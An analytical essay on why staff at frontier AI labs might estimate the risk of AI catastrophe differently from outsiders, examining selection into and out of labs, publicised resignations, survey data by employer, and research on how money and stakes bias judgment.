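# Why working at a frontier AI lab might shift judgments of AI risk

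## Who counts as an insider, and what a gap in risk estimates is made of

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Many people who build or study AI think that a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone or leave humanity permanently without control of its future, while others in the same professions consider this close to impossible. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of those three labs, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

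Staff at frontier AI labs know the systems better than almost anyone, and they earn their living by building them. Their judgment of the danger might differ from other people's for at least five reasons. Labs may attract and keep people with certain views. Salaries and company shares may bias staff, and colleagues may pull one another towards a common opinion. Staff also see models and test results that the public has not seen. And what they or their employers say may differ from what they believe. How far an outsider should defer to them depends on which of these explanations hold, and how strongly.

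### The people inside

Here, an insider is an employee of a frontier lab. Everyone else is an outsider, including academics, professional forecasters, engineers at ordinary software firms, and the general public. Employment is at least something one can check, but the definition is crude. An engineer who resigned last month counts as an outsider, though she may still own shares and remember confidential results. So does a professor who consults for a lab one day a week.

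Insiders also differ from one another. Founders and senior executives own large stakes and speak for the company. Safety researchers, who test models for dangerous abilities and look for ways to control them, often took the job because they were worried about the danger. Other researchers and engineers make the models more capable. Product, sales, legal and support staff may hold the same kind of shares as the engineers but know little more about unreleased models than an attentive newspaper reader. These groups could give quite different estimates of the risk, so an average for "the lab" depends on how many people from each group it includes.

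Most of what the public hears comes from the first group. *Views of prominent AI developers on risk from AI*, a collection of quotations compiled by the research group AI Impacts, gives three reasons to listen to developers. They often understand the technology best, they may have better access to the state of the art, and they often make the decisions that drive the industry. AI Impacts also warns of strong selection bias in whom the collection quotes and which of their words it includes, and a dozen much-quoted executives are a poor sample of companies with thousands of employees.

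### What a risk estimate states

A risk estimate, which people in the field call "p(doom)", is a stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent disaster. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so the number expresses a degree of belief. Its meaning is clear only if the speaker specifies the outcome, the time period and the conditions it assumes, and speakers often leave out at least one of these.

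The most visible difference between risk estimates is the outcome they refer to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of arguments about AI risk, notes that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, then lists the estimates of eleven well-known people in a single column, from under 0.01% to 99.9%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is listed at 10–25%. As quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), he was talking about something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That includes disasters that most of humanity would survive, so someone could give the same estimate and still put the chance of extinction at 2%.

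The period an estimate covers matters just as much. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, told the *Financial Times* in 2024 that a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years would be a reasonable number to give governments. If the annual risk stayed constant, that would be a 41% chance over a century (1 − 0.9⁵). Even without that assumption, 10% over two decades and 10% over all future time are different estimates.

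Survey respondents do not seem to pay as much attention to the time period as this arithmetic would require. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI venues, and asked them about extinction in several ways. One question, with no time limit, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. It is more plausible that many respondents gave a general impression of danger, which the time limit hardly affected, than that researchers place nearly all of the risk in the next 100 years.

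Two kinds of condition are common. One is that AI reaches a certain level. In the same 2023 survey, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, given AI that can outperform humans on all tasks. These estimates leave out any doubt about whether such AI will arrive. Suppose a lab researcher is 90% sure that it will arrive this century and a professor is 30% sure, and both think it would then be fatal with probability 10%. Ignoring other routes to disaster, their unconditional estimates are 9% and 3%. The gap comes entirely from their disagreement about whether such AI will arrive this century.

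The other kind of condition is that development continues unimpeded. Suppose someone thinks that unimpeded development has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, that governments or the companies themselves have a 40% chance of stepping in effectively, and that the risk would then fall to 2%. Her unconditional estimate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 2%, or about 13%. Comparing her 20% with a colleague's unconditional 13% would make them appear to disagree when they don't. This matters particularly for insiders, because an employee's trust that her own company would stop in time lowers her unconditional estimate but not her conditional one.

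No one has measured how much the word "unimpeded" changes people's answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) comes closest. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard, audience members answered the 2023 extinction question with a parenthetical "unimpeded" condition added. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band and their mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the AI researchers. The paper attributes the difference to several factors: people who attend such events are self-selected, the two populations differ, the answers were given in bands instead of free numbers, AI progressed rapidly in the more than two years between the surveys, and the wording changed. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of the added condition, but it does show that "outsiders" are not a single group with one opinion.

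The size of the gap also depends on whether it is measured with means or medians. A mean of 16.2% with a median of 5% indicates a skewed distribution, in which most people give low estimates and a minority give very high ones. If 90 people in a workforce of 100 say 5% and 10 say 80%, the mean is 12.5%. If 15 of those who say 5% are replaced by people who say 80%, the mean nearly doubles, to about 24%, while the median stays at 5%. A lab that employs a modest number of very worried people could therefore have a high mean and an ordinary median.

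### The six parts of a gap

Suppose that insiders and outsiders have answered the same question, with the same outcome, period and condition. Subtract the outsiders' mean estimate from the insiders' mean estimate. The result is the observed gap, positive if insiders put the risk higher, and one can write it as a sum:

observed gap = selection at entry + selective exit + influence of money + influence of colleagues + private evidence + difference between stated and held views

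Any of the six can be positive or negative.

- Selection at entry is the difference that already exists between people who join a lab and people who do not. It is positive if the work attracts the worried, negative if the worried refuse to apply.
- Selective exit is the change in the staff average that comes about because people with certain views leave sooner than the rest. When the most worried resign, it is negative.
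- The influence of money is the change in people's views that pay and shares cause, mainly by motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. The obvious direction is down, towards "our work is safe", but a person whose shares gain value from the idea of immensely powerful AI may also come to believe more readily in its dangers.
- The influence of colleagues is the effect of conformity, of moving one's view towards that of the group, and its sign depends on what the group thinks.
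- Private evidence is the effect of results, models and incidents that people know about inside a lab and not yet outside it. An alarming test raises estimates; a safeguard that works better than expected lowers them.
- The difference between stated and held views is what remains when people say something other than what they believe. Staff may play the risk down to protect the company, or play it up because alarm attracts attention, funds or regulation that suits them.

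The first two terms are selection, and the next three are influence, a change that working at the lab brings about. The distinction rests on a quantity that nobody can observe, namely what an insider would believe today had she never taken the job. Write $h^0$ for that belief, $h$ for the belief she holds now and $s$ for what she says. With bars for averages, $I$ for insiders and $O$ for outsiders who have never worked at a lab (so that $h^0$ and $h$ coincide for them), the sum follows by adding and subtracting the same quantities:

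$$\bar s_I-\bar s_O=\underbrace{(\bar h^0_I-\bar h_O)}_{\text{selection}}+\underbrace{(\bar h_I-\bar h^0_I)}_{\text{influence}}+\underbrace{(\bar s_I-\bar h_I)-(\bar s_O-\bar h_O)}_{\text{stated minus held}}$$

The last bracket includes outsiders because they can also say something other than what they believe. An academic might understate the risk of extinction for fear of ridicule, and a campaigner might overstate it.

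This identity always holds, so it doesn't explain the gap by itself. Splitting influence further into money, colleagues and evidence requires a convention, because the three interact. An engineer who reads an incident report also hears her colleagues' interpretation of it and owns shares that could lose value because of the incident, so there is no unique way to divide her change of mind among the three. Exit and influence are also hard to separate. If a test result convinces a researcher that the work is too dangerous and he resigns over it, his change of mind disappears from the insiders' average, which makes it look as though the evidence hardly moved anyone.

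The terms can have opposite signs, so a small gap does not imply small effects. In an invented example, selection at entry might add 6 percentage points, exit subtract 2, money subtract 4, colleagues add 1, private evidence add 3 and reticence subtract 2. The observed gap would then be 2 points, which most surveys would report as no difference. An outsider would still want to correct for the 4 points due to money and keep the 3 points due to private evidence.

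### What surveys by employer have found

Three surveys of AI experts, conducted or published in 2024 and 2025, compare people by type of employer. None measures the left side of the equation above, but each gives some idea of its likely size.

The survey closest to this subject is also the smallest, with 111 respondents. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference. He sorted the respondents by what they worked on: academic researchers (66%), industry engineers or researchers (16%), AI safety researchers (9%) and others. Despite its title, the paper compares these groups by their agreement with statements, not by probabilities. The average response to "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" was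 1.57 among safety researchers, 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among industry staff, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The 0.3-point gap between academia and industry is weak evidence of a real difference. The smaller of the two groups was 16% of the 111 respondents, or about 18 people, and its published averages look like averages of 14 people's answers. The standard deviation across the whole sample was 1.19, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.3, roughly the same size as the gap. Answers to the other statements don't follow the same pattern either. Industry staff agreed slightly less than academics that artificial general intelligence (AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists) is too far off to worry about, and less that safety work wastes time.

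The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is far larger, more than three standard errors even with so few people. But most of the safety researchers came from one AI safety fellowship, ERA:AI in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Safety researchers may also work at a lab, a university or a charity. Opinions may therefore differ more by what people work on than by who employs them, and comparing a lab that employs many safety researchers with a computer science department would mix up the two differences.

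O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), at University College London, surveyed a much larger sample and asked a different question. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they wrote in June 2024 to 99,516 people who had published AI papers. About 7.6% (7,595) started the survey, and the team analysed 4,260 completed responses. They sorted by hand the 3,718 answers to the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk was the main worry in 3.4% of these answers, behind malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). A separate category for alignment and control, meaning whether AI systems will do what people want, took 4.0%. Karanam, the survey's main coder, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the share for existential risk was consistent between academia and industry.

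That result concerns researchers' priorities, which are only a loose guide to the probabilities they would give. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance can still be most worried about fraud next year, and O'Donovan and colleagues chose the open question because they think that asking for probabilities hides uncertainty and shuts out other concerns. Where they did find differences by sector, firm staff tended to be calmer about AI's dangers. They were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks, and more of them named hype as their main worry (7% against 4%). The split was sharper between those who think AGI is inevitable and those who do not: 5% of the first group named existential risk or alignment, against 1% of the second.

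The widest gap by employer is in trust in companies. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 US-based experts who had been authors or presenters at 21 AI conferences. The survey ran from August to October 2024. Of the experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups were much closer on the government's ability to regulate AI, with 56% and 48% respectively having little or no confidence in it.

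So the industry experts' greater trust is concentrated on employers like their own rather than on institutions generally. Bias from money would produce that pattern, but so would selection, since people who distrust companies tend to avoid working for them, and so would knowledge, if firms behave better than professors suppose. Part of the gap may also come from who replied, because Pew did not weight the expert answers and presents them as the views of respondents only. If distrustful academics were 1.5 times as likely to respond as trusting ones, a true distrustful share of 50% would appear as 60%, accounting for almost half of the 21-point gap.

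All three surveys define industry broadly. Field's category includes any engineer or researcher in machine learning or a related field. The London sample includes anyone at a firm who published an AI paper between 2020 and early 2024, and 23% of its respondents worked in industry or government. Pew's conference list includes trade events such as the AI and Big Data Expo and the AI Hardware and Edge AI Summit, so its private-company experts may include people who sell chips or run data systems for a bank. If one industry respondent in twenty worked at a frontier lab, and lab staff differed from the rest of industry by 20 percentage points, the industry average would move by one point. Academia and industry could therefore have equal shares even if lab staff differed greatly from both, in either direction.

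No representative survey of frontier lab staff on this question appears to have been published as of October 2026, so the size and even the sign of the observed gap are unknown. Evidence about its separate components has to come from who joins and who resigns, research on money and conformity in other professions, what staff say in public, and what they do when speaking would mean giving something up.

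## Selection: who joins a frontier lab, and who leaves

Selection at entry alone can produce a large gap in risk estimates, even if nobody changes their mind at work. Suppose 1,000 people could take a job at a lab, of whom 500 put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 300 at 10% and 200 at 50%, a mean of 13.5%. If the least worried are the most likely to join, and 20%, 15% and 2% of the three groups do so, the lab gets 149 people with a mean estimate of about 5%. If 2%, 15% and 20% join instead, it gets 95 people with a mean of about 26%. Someone who surveyed both labs would find a fivefold difference in mean estimates, and might attribute it to salaries, colleagues or secret test results.

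The general rule is short. Write $p$ for a candidate's risk estimate and $r$ for the probability that a candidate with that estimate ends up on the staff. Then

$$\bar p_{\text{hired}}-\bar p_{\text{candidates}}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,p)}{\bar r}$$

where the covariance measures how far joining rates and estimates rise together, and $\bar r$ is the average joining rate. For the calm lab this gives −0.0126 / 0.149, or −8.5 percentage points. Only relative rates matter, so a pay rise that doubles everyone's chance of joining changes nothing. Nor does it matter who does the choosing. A worried engineer who turns down an offer and a worried engineer whom the company turns down have the same effect on the average.

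### Founders and recruits who took the risk seriously

The case that labs attract people worried about AI risk is strongest for Anthropic, which a group of employees left OpenAI to found in 2021. El Observador's *La lista de investigadores que dejaron OpenAI y Anthropic con advertencias públicas* (2026) reports that one of them, Benjamin Mann, later said they had felt safety was not the priority at OpenAI when it mattered most. People who start a company for that reason presumably hire others who share their concern. By late 2025 enough such people had joined that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years studying AI risk and related questions at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took seriously the objection that Anthropic already employed too much of the AI safety community's talent, though he still decided to join.

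Some lab employees give high estimates of the risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026). But Hubinger works on preventing this outcome, and a company can employ dozens of people like him while the median estimate among its staff remains low.

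OpenAI also recruits on its mission. In July 2025 its head of recruiting, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, told an online audience that candidates like the idea of building AGI and bringing it to humanity responsibly. He had previously run the company's work on catastrophic risks, according to his biography in OpenAI's *Careers at the Frontier* (2025). In remarks summarised in OpenAI's *Joaquin at the Forum* (2025), he said people want to work with "like-minded people", whom he described as doers who don't sit around asking for permission and who want to jump into the unknown. A company that hires for boldness may end up with staff who expect things to turn out well, even if its recruiters never ask about AI risk. This assumes that bold people give lower estimates of risk, which is a plausible guess.

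### People who stay away

An OpenAI researcher who posts as leogao thinks selection there mostly works the other way. Many people who are convinced that AI threatens human existence won't take a job at OpenAI, leogao wrote, and stress is a major reason why the deeply concerned people who do join often quit. In leogao's view, most of the remaining staff have no strong belief in either direction, because for most people a job is just a job. They avoid projects they consider completely doomed and like ones that are exciting and fashionable. These are one employee's impressions, and leogao gives no counts to support them. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, from February 2026, also gives no counts for its statement that most people at the labs remained bullish about steering the technology without damage to society.

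Some people who refuse lab jobs want others to refuse them too. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an opponent of lab work urges 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that many people worried about AI follow, to stop recommending these jobs, and would "rather see less talented sketchy-looking people" take them. In *Devil's Advocate*, a contributor argues that a boycott might work while a field is still too small to make progress without the boycotters, but that once enough others are doing the work, a boycott doesn't stop it and leaves it to people who are less thoughtful and less conscientious. The contributor thinks machine learning passed that point some time ago. The two sides disagree about whether a boycott would do any good, but on either view it would leave the labs with staff who are less worried about AI risk.

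Growth has the same effect, at least at a lab whose founders were worried. According to leogao, OpenAI has roughly doubled in size every year since leogao joined, and recruits from Google or Amazon bring those companies' habits and stick together. If a lab starts with 100 people whose mean risk estimate is 30%, doubles every year with recruits whose mean is 5%, and loses nobody, then after three years the founding group is an eighth of the staff and the company's mean is 8%. After five years the mean is under 6%. Anthropic has at times grown even faster. Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles for investors, cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in November 2024 that the staff had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year. People who were there at the start of such a year make up less than a third of the company by the end. Amodei said Anthropic had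 concentrated on senior people from top companies and on theoretical physicists who learn fast, which suggests that it selected for ability at least as much as for views on extinction.

Dilution affects the average employee more than the people in charge. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, describes a share structure in which a company controlled by the seven co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Under the same structure, a separate trust will choose a majority of the board. A lab's staff could therefore become steadily calmer about AI risk while its decision-makers' estimates of that risk stay the same.

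### The most optimistic group builds

Selection also applies to whole organisations. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, describes several groups that could each take an action affecting everyone. Each group wants to do good and estimates for itself whether the action would do more good than harm. The action happens if even one group goes ahead. That group will tend to be the one with the most favourable estimate, and the most favourable of many estimates is likely to be too favourable.

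The problem gets worse as the number of groups increases. Suppose the act would be harmful and each group has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. If the groups judge independently, the chance that at least one of them acts is 16% with one group, 58% with five (1 − 0.84⁵) and 83% with ten. This can happen even if no group is greedy or careless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that a group in this position take into account that others have held back.

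If building very capable AI is such an act, the companies doing it are the ones that judged it most favourably, and outsiders should expect their estimates of the danger to be too low. But this argument is weaker for AI labs. Labs read the same papers and hire from the same universities, so their errors are not independent, and adding more labs that share an error does not make the problem worse. A group may also go ahead because it expects enormous benefits, rather than because it thinks the risk is small. Most importantly, a pessimist may start building once someone else has started. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) is that someone else may develop it anyway. The curse therefore applies better to the first company in a race than to companies that joined to keep it in check, which is roughly why Anthropic's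 founders left OpenAI.

### Why people who rate the risk high still join

Carlsmith's essay about his move to Anthropic is the most detailed account of someone joining a lab despite a high estimate. His new job was to help write the document that specifies the character and behaviour of Claude, the company's AI model. In the same essay he gave a double-digit probability that the technology companies like Anthropic are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. He also wrote that:

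- Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing such a disaster or playing an important part in it;
- neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and the best plan he knows of amounts to getting lucky or getting AI systems to solve the problem in time;
- the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk, and a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to go on.

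Since he wrote this before his first day, working there cannot have caused it.

He joined because he thought the job might be his best way to help. Some useful things can be done only by a frontier company, or done unusually well by one, such as setting good practice for testing dangerous models, publishing credible evidence of danger and supporting regulation. He thinks these benefits currently outweigh the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race, and he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without Anthropic. He is less sure of this than he would like, but he doesn't think his decision depends on it, because a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. He thinks some people he knows are right to work at institutions he considers much worse than Anthropic.

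Some people who share Carlsmith's estimate think the only sensible project is to restrain AI development, and to do it from outside the labs. Carlsmith also supports restraint, but he argues that a pause gives people time to work out how to make AI systems safe, so someone has to be doing that work. He adds that several of the useful things a lab can do also make restraint easier.

*Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, covers the more practical considerations. Labs have unreleased models, a great deal of computing power and some of the best experimental safety research, and results found there can be applied sooner to models that people use. They also pay extremely well, and one commenter thought that money and status were the main reason people go. Among the reasons against joining, independent evaluators such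 as METR and Apollo Research can publicly contradict a company, which its employees can hardly do. Far more people want to work on lab safety teams than the labs can hire, so the next candidate might do the job almost as well. Individuals also seldom change a company's direction. In spring 2024 many safety-focused employees, some very senior, left OpenAI because they had lost confidence that its leaders would prioritize safety enough.

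These arguments suggest that people with middling estimates are the most likely to join for safety reasons. Someone who puts the risk at 30% and thinks good work inside a lab could lower it to 29% has a strong reason to apply, but someone at 95% who thinks nothing done inside will help does not. Someone at 1% doesn't need a moral argument and takes the job for the usual reasons. If 20% of the middle group and 10% of each other group joined from the 1,000 candidates, the 130 recruits would have a mean estimate of 12.7%, close to the candidates' 13.5%. Comparing these means in a survey would not reveal the selection, even though the middle group would make up nearly half of the recruits and only 30% of the candidates.

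Some jobs probably also select for people who are more worried about AI, and others for people who are less worried. Before Carlsmith started at Anthropic, his impression was that he was substantially more worried about AI systems acting against their makers' intentions than the median person there, among both leadership and staff. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* likewise warned newcomers that the median person at a lab may be less scared than they are. Field's survey similarly found a far larger gap between safety researchers and everyone else than between academia and industry. If nine-tenths of a lab's staff arrive with a mean estimate of 5%, and the other tenth, a safety team, arrive with 26%, the company's mean is about 7%. That is roughly half the candidates' mean, although the employees the public hears from on this subject are mostly well above it.

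### Who leaves

Physicists can cool a trapped gas by letting its fastest atoms escape. Each escaping atom carries off more than its share of the energy, so the remaining gas is colder although no single atom has had to slow down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, applied the idea to beliefs in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007). He wanted to explain why cults often come out of a failed prophecy more fervent than before. The conventional explanation is that individual members become more fanatical in order to avoid admitting a mistake. Yudkowsky proposed that the sceptical members leave first, which makes the remaining group more fanatical on average even if no member has changed. The change may then feed on itself, because those who stay no longer hear the moderates' arguments. (The political theorist Russell Hardin had suggested the mechanism earlier, according to a commenter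 on *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs current example*.)

If the most worried employees are the most likely to leave a lab, an alarming incident could lower the average estimate of risk among staff, because it would give those employees more reason to resign. Yudkowsky calls this effect evaporative cooling, and his evidence for it consists of anecdotes about a flying-saucer cult, Ayn Rand's followers and an internet mailing list. The mechanism doesn't determine whether the most worried or the least worried employees will leave first. A lab that became very cautious might lose its most impatient people to a faster competitor, which would raise its average estimate.

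The rule for hiring also applies to exit, with $r$ now standing for the probability of staying. In the worried lab of 95 people, if 5% of those who put the risk at 1% or 10% resign each year, and 25% of those who put it at 50%, the mean estimate falls from 26% to about 24% after one year and 19% after three. The effect of exit accumulates over the years, but it is slower than that of hiring because the chance of joining can easily differ tenfold between groups, while the chance of staying another year rarely does.

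The best count of departures covers only the ones that made news. El Observador, a Uruguayan newspaper, listed eleven between the founding of Anthropic and March 2026 in which people made public complaints:

| Date | Who | Leaving | Stated concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Founders of Anthropic | OpenAI | Safety was not the priority |
| 15 February 2024 | William Saunders | OpenAI | The need for "lifeboats" even if developers think the system safe |
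| By 17 April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI | Lost confidence that leaders would act responsibly around the time of AGI |
| 14 May 2024 | Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI | Transparency, among others |
| 16 May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI | Safety took second place to products |
| 31 May 2024 | Carroll Wainwright | OpenAI | Much less trust in the company's mission |
| 5 June 2024 | Todor Markov | OpenAI | The founding charter could become a smokescreen |
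| 15 November 2024 | Richard Ngo | OpenAI | Hard to trust that his work there would benefit the world |
| 29 November 2024 | Rosie Campbell | OpenAI | Growing unease about internal changes |
| 9 February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic | Pressure to set aside what matters most |
| 7 March 2026 | Caitlin Kalinowski | OpenAI | The company's agreement with the Pentagon |

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was the twelfth.

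Eight of the eleven left OpenAI in 2024, and none left in 2025. This timing fits Yudkowsky's picture of a shock followed by an exodus, since OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he had returned within days with the support of most of the staff. We would also expect this pattern if resignations simply encourage other resignations, or if journalists paid most attention to the subject in 2024.

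Most of the complaints that departing employees have stated are about the company, and few are about the size of the risk. But losing trust in an employer still raises a person's unconditional estimate of the risk, and when she resigns, the staff average no longer includes that higher estimate. According to leogao, most people who cared about extinction and left OpenAI did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. Whatever their motives, such departures lower the staff average as long as the unhappy employees are disproportionately the worried ones.

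El Observador's list misses some cases. It omits an OpenAI researcher who, Axios reported, left over ethical concerns in the same week as Sharma. It also leaves out people who gave no safety reason, among them Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who resigned on 14 May 2024. His farewell message expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial". Contributors to *Ilya Sutskever has officially left OpenAI* debated the phrase at the time, and some suspected he was being polite. Shortly afterwards he founded Safe Superintelligence, as Infobae's *Cómo el temor a una IA fuera de control* (2026) points out. Infobae also warns against reading every exit as a protest, since some people left OpenAI because of ill health, cancelled projects or better offers. The same caution applies to the departures of summer 2026. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as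 head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported the departure of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety. Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics, and Josh Achiam, who had led a team on the company's mission, followed within weeks. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* lists all three, and cautions that it would be unfair to generalize about OpenAI's safety staff without evidence that the decisions were connected.

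Some people leave because they are fired. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they had been warning colleagues about new model designs that would be harder to understand or control, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Either way, OpenAI now has three fewer employees raising that concern.

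A dozen well-publicised departures can barely change the average estimate of AI risk at a large company. Anthropic had 1,097 employees in 2025 by Contrary Research's count. If their mean estimate were 10% and two people at 50% resigned, the mean would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The effect on a small team can be large. If eight people at 60% leave a safety team of 40 whose mean is 30%, the mean of those who remain falls to 22.5%. Selective exit would noticeably change the company's average only if many others left quietly, and nobody outside the labs has the resignation rates needed to check.

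Some departures only move worried people from one lab to another. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that several former OpenAI employees have gone to Anthropic. If two labs each have 100 staff with a mean risk estimate of 15%, and ten people with estimates of 50% move from one to the other, the first lab's mean drops to 11% and the second's rises to 18%, while the mean across both stays at 15%. Comparing one lab with another therefore exaggerates how far people in the industry differ from people outside it.

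### Selection among outsiders

The outsiders whom people often turn to when they distrust insiders, such as professional forecasters and safety researchers at charities and universities, are self-selected too. Few people devote their careers to AI safety if they think the risk is negligible, and those who study any unusual argument for years mostly found it persuasive to begin with. A forecaster who comes to believe that AI will probably kill everyone may well give up forecasting to work on the problem, which lowers the average risk estimate among the remaining forecasters.

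This reply is right about safety researchers but much weaker when applied to forecasters. Suppose the 1,000 people in the hiring example are all forecasters, and AI safety charities recruit 20 of the 200 who put the risk at 50%, three of the 300 who put it at 10%, and nobody who puts it at 1%. The 23 recruits have a mean estimate of 45%, and the 977 who carry on forecasting have a mean of 12.8%, less than a point below the original group's mean. A small group can be very unrepresentative of a larger one, yet its departure may barely change the average of those who remain. Forecasters may also be unusual because they earn their reputations on questions that resolve within months or a few years, which may favour people who expect the world to go on much as before.

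With these numbers, safety researchers at the charities and engineers at the calm lab would be 40 percentage points apart before any of them started work. This doesn't make either group wrong, and anyone who examined the arguments carefully before joining a charity or a lab has an opinion worth hearing. But agreement within such a group is much weaker evidence than it seems. If 23 people work at an organisation because they think the risk is high, they are bound to agree that it is, so their agreement should count for far less than that of 23 people picked at random.

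## Pay and equity: whether money leads staff to discount the risk

Unlike selection, bias from money would mean that lab staff change their minds about the risk, or fail to when they should, because one view pays better than another.

The psychologist Ziva Kunda explained how this could happen in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of earlier experiments. She argued that people who want a particular answer can't believe whatever they like, because they need reasons that they think would persuade a neutral observer. But their preference affects what they remember, which rules of thumb they apply, and how hard they look for faults in evidence they dislike. In one of her experiments, people read an article claiming that caffeine endangers women's health. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, while men's consumption made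 no such difference.

An employee who discounts the risk because of her pay can do so sincerely, so honesty doesn't protect her from the bias. Evidence can limit it, since an engineer can't persuade herself that a bridge is standing after it has collapsed. Estimates of AI risk have no such check, and someone who would be more comfortable with 3% than with 15% can find respected researchers and serious arguments to support the lower figure.

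### Litigants and auditors

The cleanest evidence that a stake in the outcome can distort judgment comes from a mock lawsuit. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave 94 pairs of students the documents of a case in which a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair acted for the motorcyclist and the other for the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a judge would award, and earned a small bonus if the guess was close. In the half of the pairs that learned their roles before reading the documents, the motorcyclist's side guessed $18,555 more than the driver's side on average, and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. In the half that learned their roles after reading, the average gap was $6,936, and 6% failed to settle.

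All of the students read the same pages and had the same reason to guess accurately, so most of the bias must have entered while they were reading. This suggests distinguishing two groups of lab employees that surveys don't separate. Some, like Carlsmith, studied the arguments about AI risk for years before a lab offered them a job. Others came from ordinary software firms and first thought seriously about extinction when they already owned shares. If the experiment's result applies to lab employees, the second group's views deserve more suspicion, even if both groups hold the same amount of equity.

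Knowing about the bias doesn't seem to help much. In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Samuel Issacharoff told some students about it, and their predictions were no less biased. When students had to list the weaknesses in their own side's case, 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% without the exercise. It is therefore little reassurance if a lab researcher says she is aware of the incentives, and more if she has written out the best case for closing her own project.

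Conflicts of interest may bias what people believe as well as what they say. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman asked participants to value a fictional company that was up for sale. Some acted for the buyer or the seller, and others audited the valuation for one side. They stated a value publicly, then gave a private estimate, with higher pay for greater accuracy. The private estimates favoured the client much as the public ones did, which suggests that participants believed what they had said. Professionals are susceptible to bias too. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore reported an experiment in which 139 working auditors judged some ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working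 for an outside party.

The stakes in these experiments were trivial. People became biased after a few minutes on one side of a dispute, so it isn't clear that a larger sum would bias them more, or that giving the money away would remove the bias. The results may reflect loyalty as much as pay.

### What staff own

Much of the pay at frontier labs is equity, meaning a stake in the company. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, and a restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise of a share. Both normally vest, meaning they become the employee's own in instalments as long as she stays. If she leaves, she usually loses whatever has not vested.

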